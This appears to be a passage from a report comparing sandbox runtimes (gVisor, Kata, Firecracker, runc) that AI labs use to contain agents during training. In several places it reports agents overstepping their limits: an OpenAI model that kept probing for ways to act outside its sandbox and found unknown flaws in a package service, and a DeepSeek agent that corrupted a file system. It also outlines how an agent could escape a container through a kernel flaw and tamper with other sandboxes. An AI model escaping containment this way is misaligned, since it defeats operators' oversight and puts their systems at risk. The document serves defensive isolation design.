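Reflection AI began with gVisor alone. As it added more complex tasks to Beam's training and evaluation, including tasks that start several Docker containers inside the sandbox, a growing number ran into Linux features that gVisor lacked or subtle differences in behavior. Some of these tasks came from outside benchmarks that the company considered a high priority.

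Reflection AI moved these tasks to Kata Containers with Cloud Hypervisor, which gives them a real Linux kernel, and kept gVisor for the others. The company said it switched for compatibility, although the change also strengthened the isolation boundary in some respects. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Kata was almost a drop-in replacement. Reflection AI already enforced its network policy outside the runtime, which probably made the change easier.

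Reflection AI may have chosen Cloud Hypervisor over Firecracker partly because of storage, though it doesn't give this as a reason. According to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* documentation, Firecracker can't use the file-system setup that Kubernetes machines normally have for container images. An operator has to install a different storage component first, or the sandbox won't start.

Tencent responded to similar compatibility problems by repairing gVisor. That makes sense for a company whose engineers can fix gVisor's Linux implementation and contribute the changes. For a smaller team with a few important failing tasks, adding a second runtime may be less work, but the team then has to maintain both runtimes.

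### Amazon stays with containers

Before building its own containers, Amazon's team used Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a sandbox service that Amazon offers to customers. At the time, the service had a single sandbox size and couldn't run custom task images. By default, it allowed 1,000 sessions at once, whereas one later training campaign had up to 1,728 attempts in progress.

Amazon's team got higher limits for starting sessions and running commands. But when many sessions ended at the same time, requests to stop them reached about 117 per second, and some attempts timed out. The team then built Sandman on its existing training cluster, which by mid-October had 378 machines without graphics processors.

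Yan and colleagues kept runc because microVMs needed bare-metal machines or nested virtualization, and gVisor only partly supported Sandman's packet filter. Neither objection seems decisive, because they ran CubeSandbox's microVMs with nested virtualization on the same type of machine for their comparison, and they haven't measured gVisor's overhead. Their choice is good evidence of what fits easily into an existing Kubernetes cluster, but much weaker evidence that runc is the best boundary for generated code.

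Convenience of this kind is a common reason for using containers. *Orchard* (2026), an open-source framework for training agents, also uses standard Kubernetes containers, citing existing tools, the freedom to move between cloud providers, and cheaper temporary machines. The coding model in *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) was trained with containers too, on a system that can run tens of thousands at once, so scale alone evidently doesn't force an operator to adopt microVMs.

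### Moonshot's move to Firecracker

*Kimi-Dev* (2025), Moonshot's paper on a coding model, describes a Kubernetes-based platform that runs more than 10,000 disposable sandboxes at once, with over 25,000 Docker images to choose from. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a larger model that learned partly by interacting with real and synthetic environments. That paper appeared only two months before *Kimi-Dev*, so the larger model may well have been trained on the same platform.

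For Kimi K3, Moonshot used a Firecracker-based platform called AgentENV. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports that Moonshot and the open-source group kvcache-ai published AgentENV in July 2026, together with the model's weights. The platform uses lazy loading and clears the local disk of data that has not been used recently. It handles 1.5 million images in production, about sixty times as many as Kimi-Dev's platform.

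AgentENV's developers emphasize scale and low overhead for idle environments. AgentENV can start or resume an environment from a snapshot in under 50 milliseconds, according to *AgentENV*, a software directory entry that probably repeats the developers' figure.

DeepSeek and Moonshot have also pooled some of the work. Huang and colleagues' software for loading microVM disks on demand is now part of the AgentENV project. Other operators can use it too, so they can run microVMs without doing some of the engineering that made containers the easier choice.

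### How different are the boundaries?

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five sandbox products that use different engines, the software that enforces the boundary. Three ran microVMs with the small virtual machine monitors Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and libkrun, and the other two used gVisor and runc. They tested all five with default settings on a physical Linux machine and assumed that an operator runs untrusted code on its own trusted infrastructure, which is fairly close to the situation in training.

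The comparison covered six properties of each product: the attack surface (the parts of the system that sandboxed code could try to exploit), leaks of information into the sandbox, further protections that an operator can add, past vulnerabilities, the speed of updates, and fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to find bugs). It did not rank the products overall, because operators may reasonably weight the properties differently.

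Two of the attack-surface measurements give quite different impressions:

| Measurement | Three microVM products | gVisor | runc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different host system calls observed while Python loaded data-analysis libraries | 8–25 | 41 | 62 |
| Features associated with past kernel exploits that the sandbox could reach, out of 14 | 7–12 | 5 | 11 |

The system-call counts are in the expected order, but gVisor did best on the count of risky features, and one microVM product did slightly worse than the container. Reaching a risky feature doesn't mean that an exploit will work, and a program in a microVM normally has to get through the guest's kernel before it can threaten the host. Still, the overlap between microVM and container results is a good reason not to judge a product only by the label "microVM".

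Some products limited the outer process's system calls with a seccomp filter and others didn't, even within the microVM group. The container had the same kernel version as the host because it used the host's kernel, so code inside it could have exploited a kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger if the host hadn't been patched against it.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider the update policy the most important difference for operators. The engines' developers usually had fixes ready when they disclosed a vulnerability, but products took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt new engine versions. For some versions, the delay could not be determined or was indefinite. A strong design with a known, unpatched vulnerability could therefore be a worse choice than an up-to-date container.

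Public vulnerability counts are harder to interpret. One engine had no published vulnerabilities, but it also had no public fuzzing program or academic study, so perhaps nobody had searched thoroughly. The microVM products had stronger architectures, but none had continuous public fuzzing.

The study didn't test escapes through unknown bugs, attacks between customers, or attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes. It therefore shows where the boundaries differ, but not how likely an agent is to escape from any of them.

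### The case for a shared kernel

If the aim is to contain accidents, containers on dedicated machines are a reasonable choice. These machines run only sandboxes and hold no credentials or data that would matter if a program reached them. Most accidental damage stays inside the container if the operator limits the container's resources and doesn't mount valuable folders.

The main exception is a kernel crash. On a dedicated machine, a crash destroys only sandboxes, which the trainer can replace. The trainer loses the attempts running in those sandboxes and the GPU time already used on them, but no other team's work is affected. Whether that loss is worth preventing depends on how often crashes happen, and there is little evidence on this. Huang and colleagues describe two cases but give no rate.

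In return, the operator can fit more sandboxes on each machine, rent ordinary virtual machines and use existing Docker images. Code also runs on a real Linux kernel, which avoids the compatibility problems that Reflection AI had with gVisor.

DeepSeek's containers come close to this arrangement because their virtual machines protect the physical hosts. Sandman's case is weaker because its sandboxes share machines with other workloads. Amazon could reduce the risk to those workloads by reserving some machines for sandboxes, without changing the runtime.

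### The case for a separate kernel

A dedicated machine gives less protection if an agent might try to break out. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* recommends gVisor or Kata for agents that run generated code because one kernel vulnerability is enough for an agent to escape from a container. The agent could then read the other sandboxes on the machine, alter their results, or look for a way to reach other systems from the host.

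More capable models make this more plausible, partly because they are more persistent. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped when they ran into a sandbox's limits, while a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's agents had also found previously unknown flaws in a package service before they reached Hugging Face. The kernel is a different target, but agents that can find flaws in other software will probably sometimes target it too.

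After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped research runs of its frontier models that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one by one before allowing them to resume. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now requires stronger isolation for all workloads that run model-generated code, and for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. It doesn't name the isolation technology, so it hasn't necessarily chosen microVMs.

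OpenAI applies its strictest safeguards to models with advanced hacking abilities and to all cyber-related work. DeepSeek's guidance instead matches the backend to the task, with microVMs for security exercises and containers for ordinary coding. Choosing by task works when the task predicts what the agent will do. It is less reliable when an agent stuck on an ordinary bug may start attacking its surroundings, as the DeepSeek agent that corrupted a file system did. An operator could reasonably keep containers for a weaker model and require a separate kernel for a stronger one doing the same tasks.

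The extra hardware probably wouldn't rule out microVMs. Amazon's containers cost an estimated 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the graphics processors they serve. If microVMs needed four times as many machines, which is a pessimistic reading of DeepSeek's figures, that figure would rise to 6.8–16%. For comparison, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing it covers. The engineering work that microVMs require may be a bigger obstacle.
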